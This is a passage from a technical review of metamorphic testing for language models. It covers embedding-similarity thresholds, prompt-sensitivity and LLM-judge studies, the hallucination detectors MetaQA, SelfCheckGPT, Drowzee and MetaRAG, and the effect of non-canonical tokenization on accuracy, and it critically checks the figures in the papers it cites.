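| Back translation | "The second series was better received than the first" comes back with the two series reversed |
| Inference generation | A passage that supports the base sentence loses the supporting detail, so "sewing machine" becomes "invention" |

Wang and colleagues made 5,000 triplets for each relation, mostly by taking a base sentence and a contradicting sentence from public datasets and asking an OpenAI model to write an equivalent sentence. Three people checked 800 triplets. In 94% of them, they agreed that the base was closer in meaning to the equivalent sentence than to the contradicting one, and 86.5% met the requirements for both meaning and structure.

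Some of the "contradicting" sentences don't contradict anything. If Jordan started all 16 games in 2012, it is still true that he started all 16 games. Wang and colleagues call this one-way inconsistency, because the shorter sentence follows from the longer one but not the reverse. This problem doesn't seem to explain their results, though, because embeddings did best on inference generation, which also has it, and often did worst on word swaps, where the meaning clearly changes.

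They tested 29 embedding models with seven distance measures, including cosine, for a total of 203 combinations. As a control, they replaced each contradicting sentence with one from an unrelated triplet. With this easy alternative, 177 of the combinations chose correctly more than 95% of the time. With the contradicting sentences, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best combination was right in 41.5% of tests, and 120 combinations were right in fewer than 20%.

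Three real vector databases did no better. Annoy and ScaNN, which used the same embedding model and distance by default, both fell from 99.7% to 37.7%, and Chroma fell from 70.3% to 23.8%.

### What this means for a similarity threshold

MeTMaP's results show a limit on how well a threshold can work, although MeTMaP doesn't use one. If the contradicting sentence is closer to the base sentence than the equivalent one is, any threshold that accepts the equivalent sentence also accepts the contradiction. Even with the best combination, the contradicting sentence was closer in about 58% of the triplets.

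Wang and colleagues deliberately built difficult cases, so their result doesn't estimate how often an ordinary output comparison fails. Answers like "Paris" and "a type of cheese" are much easier to tell apart. But metamorphic tests probably produce a high proportion of difficult pairs, because the source and follow-up inputs often differ by only a word or two. A model may then give two nearly identical answers in which the only error is a wrong date or a missing "not".

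Models that read both sentences together did much better than embeddings. The best, an entailment model called DeBERTa, was right in 89% of tests. An embedding model summarizes each sentence separately, so it can't choose which details to keep based on the other sentence. Reading pairs is too slow for searching a large database, because the system would have to compare the question with every stored text. A metamorphic test compares only two outputs, so it can usually use the better method.

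### Later tests of embeddings

MeTMaP's models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar problems. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), "may be available" becomes "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding, and the two versions have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

*SPARTA* (2025), a method for testing image-segmentation systems with paraphrased text, tried several thresholds for detecting paraphrases with the 2025 model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The chosen threshold, 0.825, had a precision of 0.671, so about a third of the pairs it accepted were not paraphrases.

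Frias examined a working system that flags a rewritten instruction as changed in meaning when its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites with changed meanings and 15 faithful ones, and it accepted all 71. The changed ones scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. In one of his two sets of texts, every change from an obligation to a recommendation, such as "must" to "should", scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

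However, some embedding models can detect reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared similar proportions of words with the original, the two best models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that MeTMaP's worse-than-chance results came partly from comparing contradictions that share many words with equivalents that share fewer. But the best similarity threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few. A tester comparing free-form answers will usually have both kinds of pair, so no single threshold will be best for all of them.

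Frias also found that an entailment model was less reliable than one would expect from MeTMaP's 89%. Its area under the curve, the measure used earlier for AEON, was 0.83 on one set of texts but 0.53 on another written in a separate session. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the true value there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. All his test sets were small, and one person labelled them, so his figures are better evidence that a comparison can fail on new text than of how often it will.

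### Moving the threshold

A tester who uses a similarity score has to trade off false alarms against missed faults. In an invented example, four pairs of answers with the same meaning score 0.95, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.55, and four pairs with different meanings score 0.96, 0.82, 0.61 and 0.30.

Under an equivalence relation, the test reports a violation when the score is below the threshold. For this case, we assume that the four pairs with the same meaning are correct and that each of the others contains a fault. Under a difference relation, the test reports a violation when the score is at or above the threshold. For this case, we assume that the right answer should have changed, so the pairs with the same meaning contain the faults.

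| Threshold | Equivalence: false alarms | Equivalence: missed faults | Difference: false alarms | Difference: missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the threshold makes the program label more pairs as different. Under an equivalence relation, this catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Under a difference relation, the tester wants the outputs to be different, so the same change lets more pairs pass, which causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

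This is why Cho and colleagues' thresholds of 0.8 for equivalence and 0.4 for difference were both stricter than METAL's 0.6.

The pair that scores 0.96 is like one of MeTMaP's contradictions. Under the equivalence relation, a threshold high enough to catch it would also report all four correct pairs. Under the difference relation, it is a false alarm at every threshold in the table. Difference relations are especially prone to false alarms of this kind. If a tester reverses a question and the model correctly changes "The drug is safe" to "The drug is not safe", the two answers may well score above 0.4. The test would then report a violation even though the change was correct.

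### How much instability comes from the scoring?

Many studies have found that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark correct answers wrong when they take an unexpected form.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format, for example by labelling options with numbers instead of letters, but kept the question the same. The researchers scored the results with the usual automatic methods, and again by using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each reply matched the reference answer.

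For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest as its answer, without using the model's written reply. This presumably works badly when a template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the model's most likely first word is then "I", not a letter. For questions about stories, the usual method counts the words that the answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years".

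Google's Gemma 2 showed the largest difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the usual scoring, a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range can't have such a small standard deviation. The range may really be 1.7 points.)

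They also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 in this table means that the order was always the same.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
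| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result shows that a judge isn't always necessary. The usual scoring there recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was just as consistent.

This is good evidence that rigid scoring can make a benchmark's results look unstable. It is weaker evidence that individual answers are stable, because average accuracy stays the same if a new template corrects five answers and spoils five others. A metamorphic test would detect those changes.

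Hua and colleagues also had people check individual replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but correctness varied across the templates for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond. Rigid matching can't explain these changes, since people did the scoring.

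### Evidence that the answers really change

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found much more instability even with a lenient judge. They had one language model rewrite the questions themselves, for example by adding a story, changing a name or splitting a problem into smaller questions. A second model discarded versions whose right answer had changed, and a third judged the replies, accepting "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same. They tested eight openly available models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks.

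Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the original school maths problems correctly. It got the original and every rewording right for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version right for 99.2%. The gap between the last two figures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all the models and benchmarks.

The worst-case score sounds alarming partly because one wrong answer fails the whole problem. Thakur and colleagues give about 13 rewordings per problem in one place and an average of 20 in another. If there were 13, and a model had a 93.4% chance of answering the original and each rewording correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 14 versions right on 0.934¹⁴ = 38% of problems, almost exactly Phi-4's result. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, which would raise this figure, so Phi-4 probably did do worse on the rewordings than on the originals. But the typical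 fall in accuracy must be far smaller than the drop from 93% to 38% suggests.

The results for single kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, but some of the split problems may have been faulty. In one example, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information to find the total thickness of four books. Thakur and colleagues print only part of that rewording, and the part they print asks about the thicknesses without stating them. If the rest left them out too, Phi-4 was right. Adding extra spaces turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and it is hard to see how the spaces could have changed the right answer.

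The result also depended on which models served as judge and validator, and no person checked their judgments. When Thakur and colleagues used other models in these roles, the share of problems on which a rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. They describe the measurement as reliable because the ranking of the tested models barely changed, but the share itself fell by about a quarter.

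The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and mainly measured average accuracy, while Thakur and colleagues changed the questions and counted any change in correctness. A better comparison removes some of the instability that rigid scoring creates, but the human labels and the extra spaces both suggest that some of the instability is real. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also paraphrased benchmark questions for 34 models and found that only a small fraction kept a stable accuracy. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) examines another possible cause, prompts that don't fully specify the task.

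### Judges that depend on their own wording

A language model judge avoids many of the mistakes of simpler comparisons. When Hua and colleagues checked Gemini's judgments against people's, the two agreed closely overall, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. On the questions about stories, where some pairs of answers are hard to judge, kappa was only 0.67, close to the 0.69 among the people themselves.

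A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdict can depend on how the tester words the instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge assessed the same item under two equivalent instructions, for example one asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asking whether it was "accurate". The study also repeated one instruction unchanged, which provided the kind of baseline that Cho and colleagues' repeated runs lacked.

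Rewording the instruction lowered judges' agreement with themselves more than repeating it did. The extra loss averaged 5.7 percentage points for judging facts and 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It was 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages. These averages exclude results from judges that disagreed with themselves more than 10% of the time when the instruction was repeated. No task involved deciding whether two answers agree, but that decision, like judging facts, is a choice between two labels, so the figure for facts is probably a better guide than the one for coherence.

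In a much smaller experiment with two judges and ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an equivalent prompt changed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases.

Hua and colleagues used one judging prompt per benchmark, so this kind of sensitivity would not have appeared as variation between their templates. It could still have caused the judge to make the same mistake under every template.

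*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a judge's prompt could reverse the ranking of the models it was judging, and that judges varied more than human annotators did. Combining verdicts from several prompts made the results considerably more stable. In a metamorphic test, combining verdicts this way requires several more model calls for each pair of answers, though a tester can skip them when the answers match exactly.

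## Finding made-up answers by rewording them: MetaQA

A language model can also judge its own answers to help find hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaQA, a tool that rewords a model's answer and asks the model whether each new version is true. If the model often contradicts its first answer, MetaQA flags that answer as a likely hallucination.

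Most metamorphic tests of language systems change the input and compare two outputs, but MetaQA keeps the question the same and changes the answer. It uses the rule that if an answer is true, any statement with the same meaning is also true, and any statement with the opposite meaning is false. This rule is safer than most rules about language, but MetaQA can't look up whether the statements are true, so it relies on the model to classify them as true or false.

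### From an answer to a score

MetaQA works in four steps, and the same model does the first three:

1. The model answers the question in a short sentence, the base answer.
2. It writes several rewordings of the base answer and several opposites.
3. It judges each of these statements separately, replying "yes" (true), "no" (false) or "not sure".
4. MetaQA turns each verdict into points and takes the average.

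| Verdict | Points for a rewording | Points for an opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1 | 0 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With N rewordings that get r₁, …, r_N points and M opposites that get o₁, …, o_M points, the score is

S = (Σ rᵢ + Σ oⱼ) / (N + M)

MetaQA flags the base answer if S is at least 0.5, the default threshold.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this by asking what percentage of the brain people typically use. The model's base answer was about 10%, a common myth.

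| Statements | Verdicts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewordings, such as "humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity" | 4 no, 1 yes | 4 |
| Five opposites, such as "Humans typically use more than 10% of their brains" | 3 yes, 1 no, 1 not sure | 3.5 |

The score is 7.5 / 10 = 0.75, so MetaQA flags the answer. (The paper prints only four verdicts on the rewordings. The fifth must have been "yes" for the score to come to 0.75.)

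One of the five opposites mistakenly repeated the myth, claiming that 90% of the brain is typically unused. The model correctly called this false, which should have counted against the base answer, but MetaQA gave it no points because opposites are supposed to be false. Scoring it as a rewording would have raised the total to 0.85. The mistake didn't change the result here, but it could have for an answer near the threshold. Yang and colleagues report that the models sometimes produced double negatives like this one.

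### SelfCheckGPT: asking the same question again

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which also needs no outside source of facts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model trained on plenty of text about a subject will give similar facts each time it is asked, while invented facts will vary. If a model invents a birthplace for an obscure writer, it may well invent a different one next time.

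SelfCheckGPT therefore sends the same prompt again, 20 times in the original experiment, at a temperature of 1 so that the responses can vary. In one of its five versions, a language model checks whether each new response supports each sentence of the first one. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score.

Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly biographies. People judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. The method suits invented details like these because nothing in the training text makes one invention more likely than another. But a popular myth may appear there thousands of times in the same form. When SelfCheckGPT repeated the question about the brain, most responses gave 10% again, and the score was only 0.2.

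### How many false answers MetaQA found

The experiment used 1,582 questions from three public datasets. The 817 from TruthfulQA are designed to elicit common misconceptions, the 610 from HotpotQA require combining several facts, and the 155 from FreshQA contain false premises or concern facts that may change. Yang and colleagues first had to correct 238 entries in TruthfulQA, partly because its reference answers omitted many correct ones. For instance, they added Dallas and Chicago to the list of cities that get more rain than Seattle.

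The table gives averages over the three datasets. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were false, recall is the share of false answers that were flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | MetaQA: precision / recall / F1 | SelfCheckGPT: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 / 0.504 / 0.584 | 0.625 / 0.306 / 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 / 0.686 / 0.644 | 0.654 / 0.377 / 0.455 |
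| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 / 0.432 / 0.589 | 0.584 / 0.376 / 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 / 0.328 / 0.427 | 0.521 / 0.147 / 0.229 |

MetaQA had better recall than SelfCheckGPT on all four models. SelfCheckGPT had better precision on GPT-3.5, although Yang and colleagues write that MetaQA had better precision on every model. Their abstract also gives a gain in F1 of up to 0.368, but the largest gain in the table is about 0.2. The F1 for Llama 3 on HotpotQA looks too high. The paper prints 0.567, but the precision of 0.712 and recall of 0.259 it reports would give 0.38.

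MetaQA seems most useful for the strongest model. GPT-4o answered about 147 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions (18%) wrongly. The precision and recall on that dataset imply that MetaQA found about 67 of these wrong answers and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 670 true ones. A person who read only the flagged answers would find nearly three quarters of them false.

The results are less impressive for models that are wrong about half the time. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so a tool that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. MetaQA's F1 was 0.717. For Mistral on the same questions, flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.68, compared with MetaQA's 0.5.

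The comparison may also have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues write that they ran every model at a temperature of 0.1, but also that SelfCheckGPT did best at 0.5 in early trials, so it is unclear which setting they used for it. At 0.1, repeated responses would usually agree even when the model was close to undecided, leaving SelfCheckGPT little disagreement to detect. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a 60% to 40% choice between two tokens at a temperature of 1 becomes about 69% to 31% at 0.5 and 98% to 2% at 0.1.

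Perplexity is another simple baseline. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, it scored 76 for question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, while two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored 73 and 74. But calculating perplexity requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

Yang and colleagues also varied MetaQA's settings. On GPT-3.5, it improved as they raised the number of altered statements from two, but each addition helped less, and they settled on ten. Between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, its F1 was 16% to 80% higher than SelfCheckGPT's. Three repeated runs gave similar results at thresholds up to 0.7, but precision was less stable above that. MetaQA did worse at higher temperatures, presumably because it depends on accurate rather than varied statements and verdicts. It used about 14 to 16 times as many tokens as answering the question once,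 compared with 18 to 22 times for SelfCheckGPT.

### What the score measures

A high score means the model's verdicts conflict with its base answer. If the model answers that Canberra is Australia's capital and then rejects a faithful rewording of that answer, it must be wrong at least once. But the mistake could be in the verdict, in which case MetaQA flags a true answer.

In these invented cases, the model judges five rewordings and five opposites.

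| Base answer | Verdicts on rewordings | Verdicts on opposites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the model usually rejects it | 5 no | 4 yes, 1 no | 0.9 |
| False, and the model always affirms it | 5 yes | 5 no | 0 |
| True, and the model always affirms it | 5 yes | 5 no | 0 |
| True, but the model is unsure | 5 not sure | 5 not sure | 0.5 |

The second and third cases have identical verdicts, so no threshold can separate them. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, affirms every rewording and rejects every opposite, the false answer passes, and more rewordings would not help. Cho and colleagues found the same kind of missed fault when a wrong answer stayed the same after the question changed.

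In the last case, MetaQA flags a true answer because 0.5 reaches the default threshold. The model might have the right fact about an obscure river but too little information to confirm it.

The opposites do help expose a model that replies "yes" to everything, much as a difference relation catches a classifier that always answers "neutral". Such a model would score 0 on rewordings alone but 0.5 with the opposites included, so MetaQA would flag every answer at the default threshold. Flagging every answer is no more informative than flagging none, but it is easier to notice.

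When one model does every step, a misunderstanding can also affect several of them. Suppose a model treats "inflammable" as meaning "fireproof" and answers that an inflammable liquid can't catch fire. It could then write that such a liquid "doesn't burn", accept that statement, and reject the opposite, making every step consistent with the others but wrong for the same reason.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

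Yang and colleagues don't separate false answers by how consistently the model gave them, so the nearest substitute is their results on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. MetaQA found 46% of the false answers there for GPT-4o, 55% for GPT-3.5, 51% for Llama 3 and 32% for Mistral, while SelfCheckGPT found between 11% and 30%. So a model sometimes rejects a myth that it has just repeated, which lets MetaQA detect such answers, but MetaQA still missed between 45% and 68% of the false answers, depending on the model.

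They also reported that, among the six most common categories of TruthfulQA questions, MetaQA did especially well on law and "confusion". Even in the "confusion" category, it detected at most 43% of hallucinations, with a precision of 70%.

Tan and colleagues did separate errors by consistency, although they tested other detectors. One was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Like SelfCheckGPT, it treats disagreement as a warning. Another asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability the model gave to "true". The table shows the average area under the curve (guessing would score 0.5) across four models and two sets of questions.

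| Detector | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the repeated errors because all the samples agreed. Some correct answers vary more, so the detector tended to rate the errors as safer. The more informative result is that asking the model about its answer worked less well on repeated errors but was still better than guessing.

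MetaQA also asks a model to judge statements, so its performance on repeated errors may be closer to the second row than the first. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Yang and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the simplest version of their idea, which is to ask the model whether the base answer is true without rewording it. This makes it hard to tell how much of MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT comes from the metamorphic relations and how much from simply asking for a verdict.

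*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a similar problem with detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. Their results tracked how consistent an answer was rather than whether it was correct. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and older, widely used detectors.

A second model can provide some independent evidence. SAC3, a method covered in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), rewords the question and also compares answers from different models. Tan and colleagues passed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. This raised the area under the curve for the repeated errors of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions from 0.83, using the first model alone, to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B added. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters gave a small improvement. But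 unlike MetaQA, their method requires labelled answers for training and access to the models' internals.

### Drowzee: deriving the right answers from a database

A tester needs a source of facts outside the models to catch a falsehood that every available model repeats. In *Drowzee*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, an open database of structured facts. Each fact consists of two things and the relation between them, such as "Paris, located in, France".

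Drowzee uses logical rules to derive new facts from these. One rule covers transitive relations, so if the Louvre is in Paris and Paris is in France, the Louvre is in France. Another reverses a relation, so if a horse is bigger than a cat, a cat is smaller than a horse. Others handle negation and symmetrical relations. Drowzee turns each derived fact into a question with a known yes-or-no answer, and it can chain the rules to make harder questions.

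This is close to testing with labels, since Drowzee has the right answer before it sends the model the question. The rules save people from writing the labels by hand. They also produce questions that a model is less likely to have seen, because the database may not state the derived fact anywhere.

Drowzee asks for an explanation as well as an answer, so that it can catch errors that checking the answer alone would miss. In one example, it asked Llama 2 7B whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. The model answered "yes", which is correct because both served in the First World War. But it wrote in its explanation that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars, although he died in 1945.

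To check an explanation, Drowzee extracts its facts and compares them with the ones in the database. It does this separately for the things that the facts mention and for the relations between them. The measure is the number of items that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Drowzee reports a hallucination if either value is below 0.8, so it can flag a good explanation. Suppose the database facts for the Louvre question mention the Louvre, Paris and France, and the model mentions all three but correctly adds that Paris is on the Seine. Three of the four items appear in both lists, so the value is 0.75 and Drowzee would report a hallucination.

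Li and colleagues estimated that 99.6% of Drowzee's reports were right. They examined 270 cases, all of which Drowzee classified correctly at a threshold of 0.8, and used Laplace's formula for the chance that the next case would also be classified correctly, (270 + 1) / (270 + 2). But they chose the threshold using the same 270 cases, so the estimate is probably too high.

In 7,200 tests, Drowzee reported hallucinations in 24.7% of GPT-4's responses and 42.1% of GPT-3.5's. The highest rate among the six models was 59.8%. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning and about 40% from false facts. Refusals counted as correct, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have had a rate of zero.

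Unlike MetaQA, Drowzee can catch a falsehood however consistently a model repeats it. But it can't test facts that are missing from its database, and if a fact there is out of date, it may mark a true answer wrong. It also generates its own questions, so it helps a developer assess a model but doesn't help a user check an answer they have just received.

### Checking answers against retrieved text

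In retrieval-augmented generation, the retrieved text can serve as an outside source for any question the system receives. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA to use this text. It splits an answer into single facts, then writes rewordings and opposites of each. A language model judges these against the retrieved passages instead of relying on what it learnt in training. MetaRAG assigns the same points as MetaQA, but gives the whole answer the score of its worst fact.

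In one example from Sok and colleagues, a model says ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, but the retrieved text warns against it in the third trimester. MetaRAG gives the claim a score of 0.92. The passage would contradict the claim even if the model repeated it from memory every time. But a false answer would pass if it agreed with a passage that was wrong or out of date. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to retrieval systems whose knowledge changes.

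Scoring an answer by its worst fact keeps many true statements from hiding one serious error. It also makes long answers more likely to cause false alarms, because each extra fact is another chance for a wrong verdict.

Sok and colleagues tested 26 versions of MetaRAG on 67 responses about internal company documents. People had judged that 31 of the responses contained something the passages didn't support. The version with the highest F1, 0.939, found all 31 and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 36. Over five further runs, its F1 averaged 0.911, while another version's averaged 0.940.

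These results are much better than MetaQA's, as expected when the evidence is in the prompt, but the test set was small. The researchers had also edited some responses to add or remove unsupported details, which may have made the errors easier to spot than natural ones. Every version used at least two rewordings and two opposites per fact, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they improve on a simpler system that checks each original fact against the passages once. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also describes a tool that splits answers into claims and checks them against the retrieved text.

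The handling of "not sure" matters more in MetaRAG than in MetaQA, because the passages often neither support nor contradict a made-up detail. A careful judge would then answer "not sure" to every rewording and every opposite, giving a score of exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, but they say in one place that MetaRAG flags scores above the threshold and in another that it flags scores at or above it. Under the first rule, MetaRAG would flag none of these details.

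## Changing tokens: same text split differently, and influential words removed

Rewording a text, as MetaQA does, always risks changing its meaning. Two studies from 2026 are at opposite extremes of this risk. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave models the same text split into different tokens, so the right answer stayed the same. Chen and Besenk, whose filter for invalid variants came up earlier, often changed the word that had most influenced a classifier's answer, which could easily change the right answer too.

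### One string, many token sequences

Before a language model receives a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes (an English letter is one byte) and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token. The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary. For example, "The" is a single token for the model Qwen2.5, but "T" and "he" are tokens too (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*).

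The tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order to every text, so the same text always gets the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can spell the same text, as "T" followed by "he" spells "The", but the tokenizer never produces them. If each token in a 100-token prompt could be split in just one other way, the prompt would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰.

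Retokenization replaces the canonical sequence with one of the others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the expected result as

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) whenever decode(t₁) = decode(t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are token sequences, f is the model, and decoding turns tokens back into text. This is an equivalence relation with an unusually safe input transformation. The two texts are identical, so every acceptable answer to one is acceptable for the other. (A question such as "How many tokens are in this sentence?" is an exception.)

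Two different answers can both be right, especially if the task is to write a program. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each answer for correctness instead of comparing the answers with each other. Strictly speaking, this is testing with known answers, but it shows whether a different split turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### How the splits were made

Jain and colleagues started from the canonical tokens and gave each one a fixed chance, the splitting rate, of being split again. They made 30 random versions of each prompt at each of five rates: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the canonical version, this gave 151 runs per question. They split only the text of the task this way, not the markers that structure a conversation.

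When a token could be split in several ways, each way was equally likely. To achieve this, the program weighted each possible first piece by the number of ways to finish the word. Suppose "cat" can become "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" or "c" + "a" + "t". Two of these splits start with "c" and one starts with "ca", so the program picks "c" two thirds of the time, and each split has a probability of one third. If it picked "c" and "ca" equally often, it would choose "ca" + "t" half the time.

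The main model was OLMo-2 7B Instruct, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI. Jain and colleagues tested it on four tasks:

- *MMLU.* 1,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- *GSM8K.* 1,000 school maths problems in words.
- *GSM8K Python.* The same kind of problem, but the model writes a function that returns the answer.
- *HumanEval.* 164 short programming problems, with tests that check whether the program works.

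The model always chose its most probable next token, so sampling didn't cause any of the differences between answers. Rounding could still have caused a few, but the experiment doesn't measure how many because each question was run only once with the canonical tokenization.

The scoring was also rigid. For MMLU, it counted only the first token of the reply, which had to be A, B, C or D. For GSM8K, it took the last number in the reply. One problem asks how much a tutor charges for two weeks at $12 a day. If the model replied "She charges $168 for 2 weeks", the scoring program would read the answer as 2. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from changes in how the model worded its answers.

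### How much accuracy the splits cost

On HumanEval, Jain and colleagues found that the model failed more often as the splitting rate rose, and a rate of 1 was consistently the worst. They plot these results without giving the numbers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give numbers for the same OLMo model and two others in *Broken Tokens?* (Brian Zheng is not the Zheng who led the survey of 93 studies). They tested text split at random, using the method that Jain and colleagues later adopted, and text split into single characters.

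| Model | MMLU accuracy: canonical / random / characters | GSM8K accuracy: canonical / random / characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% / 68.0% / 64.4% | 87.3% / 81.2% / 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% / 56.6% / 44.2% | 82.0% / 70.3% / 66.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.5% / 43.2% / 30.4% | 73.9% / 50.8% / 38.1% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize how much accuracy the models kept, since none had trained on such splits. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen kept 93% of its accuracy with random splits, Llama 88% and OLMo 73%. But when the text was split into single characters, OLMo's MMLU accuracy was only about five percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

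These figures also set a lower limit on inconsistency. OLMo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 23 points with random splits, so at least 23% of its answers went from right to wrong. The true share is higher if any went from wrong to right.

The results are worse outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks and found that random splits lowered accuracy, relative to its original level, by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. English was among the more stable languages. Odd splits usually make a prompt longer, but length doesn't explain the loss, because most of it remained when they used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical ones.

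They also trained Qwen on many different splits of English questions, which they call an effective way to reduce its sensitivity. The best version answered more questions correctly in every condition, but it was about as sensitive to random splits as before, losing 8.6% of its accuracy on them compared with 8.5% before the training.

### Why typos did less damage

Jain and colleagues compared retokenization with typing errors. They chose tokens at random and changed one letter in each, either doubling it or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard. An "a" could become "q", "s" or "aa". In the programming tasks, they put typos only in the docstring, the part of the prompt that describes the problem in English.

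Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the probability that at least one of k random splits leads to a correct answer. If n splits of a question produce c correct answers, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 6 of 10 splits give the right answer. One random split succeeds 60% of the time, and two give at least one success 1 − 6/45 = 87% of the time.

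A metamorphic test of the same results would instead compare the splits in pairs. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 contain one right and one wrong answer, so 53% would fail. Apart from rounding, this is twice the gain from 60% to 87%. In general, the more a second attempt helps, the more often the model's answers disagree. The curve rose on all four tasks, whereas it would have been flat if splitting made no difference.

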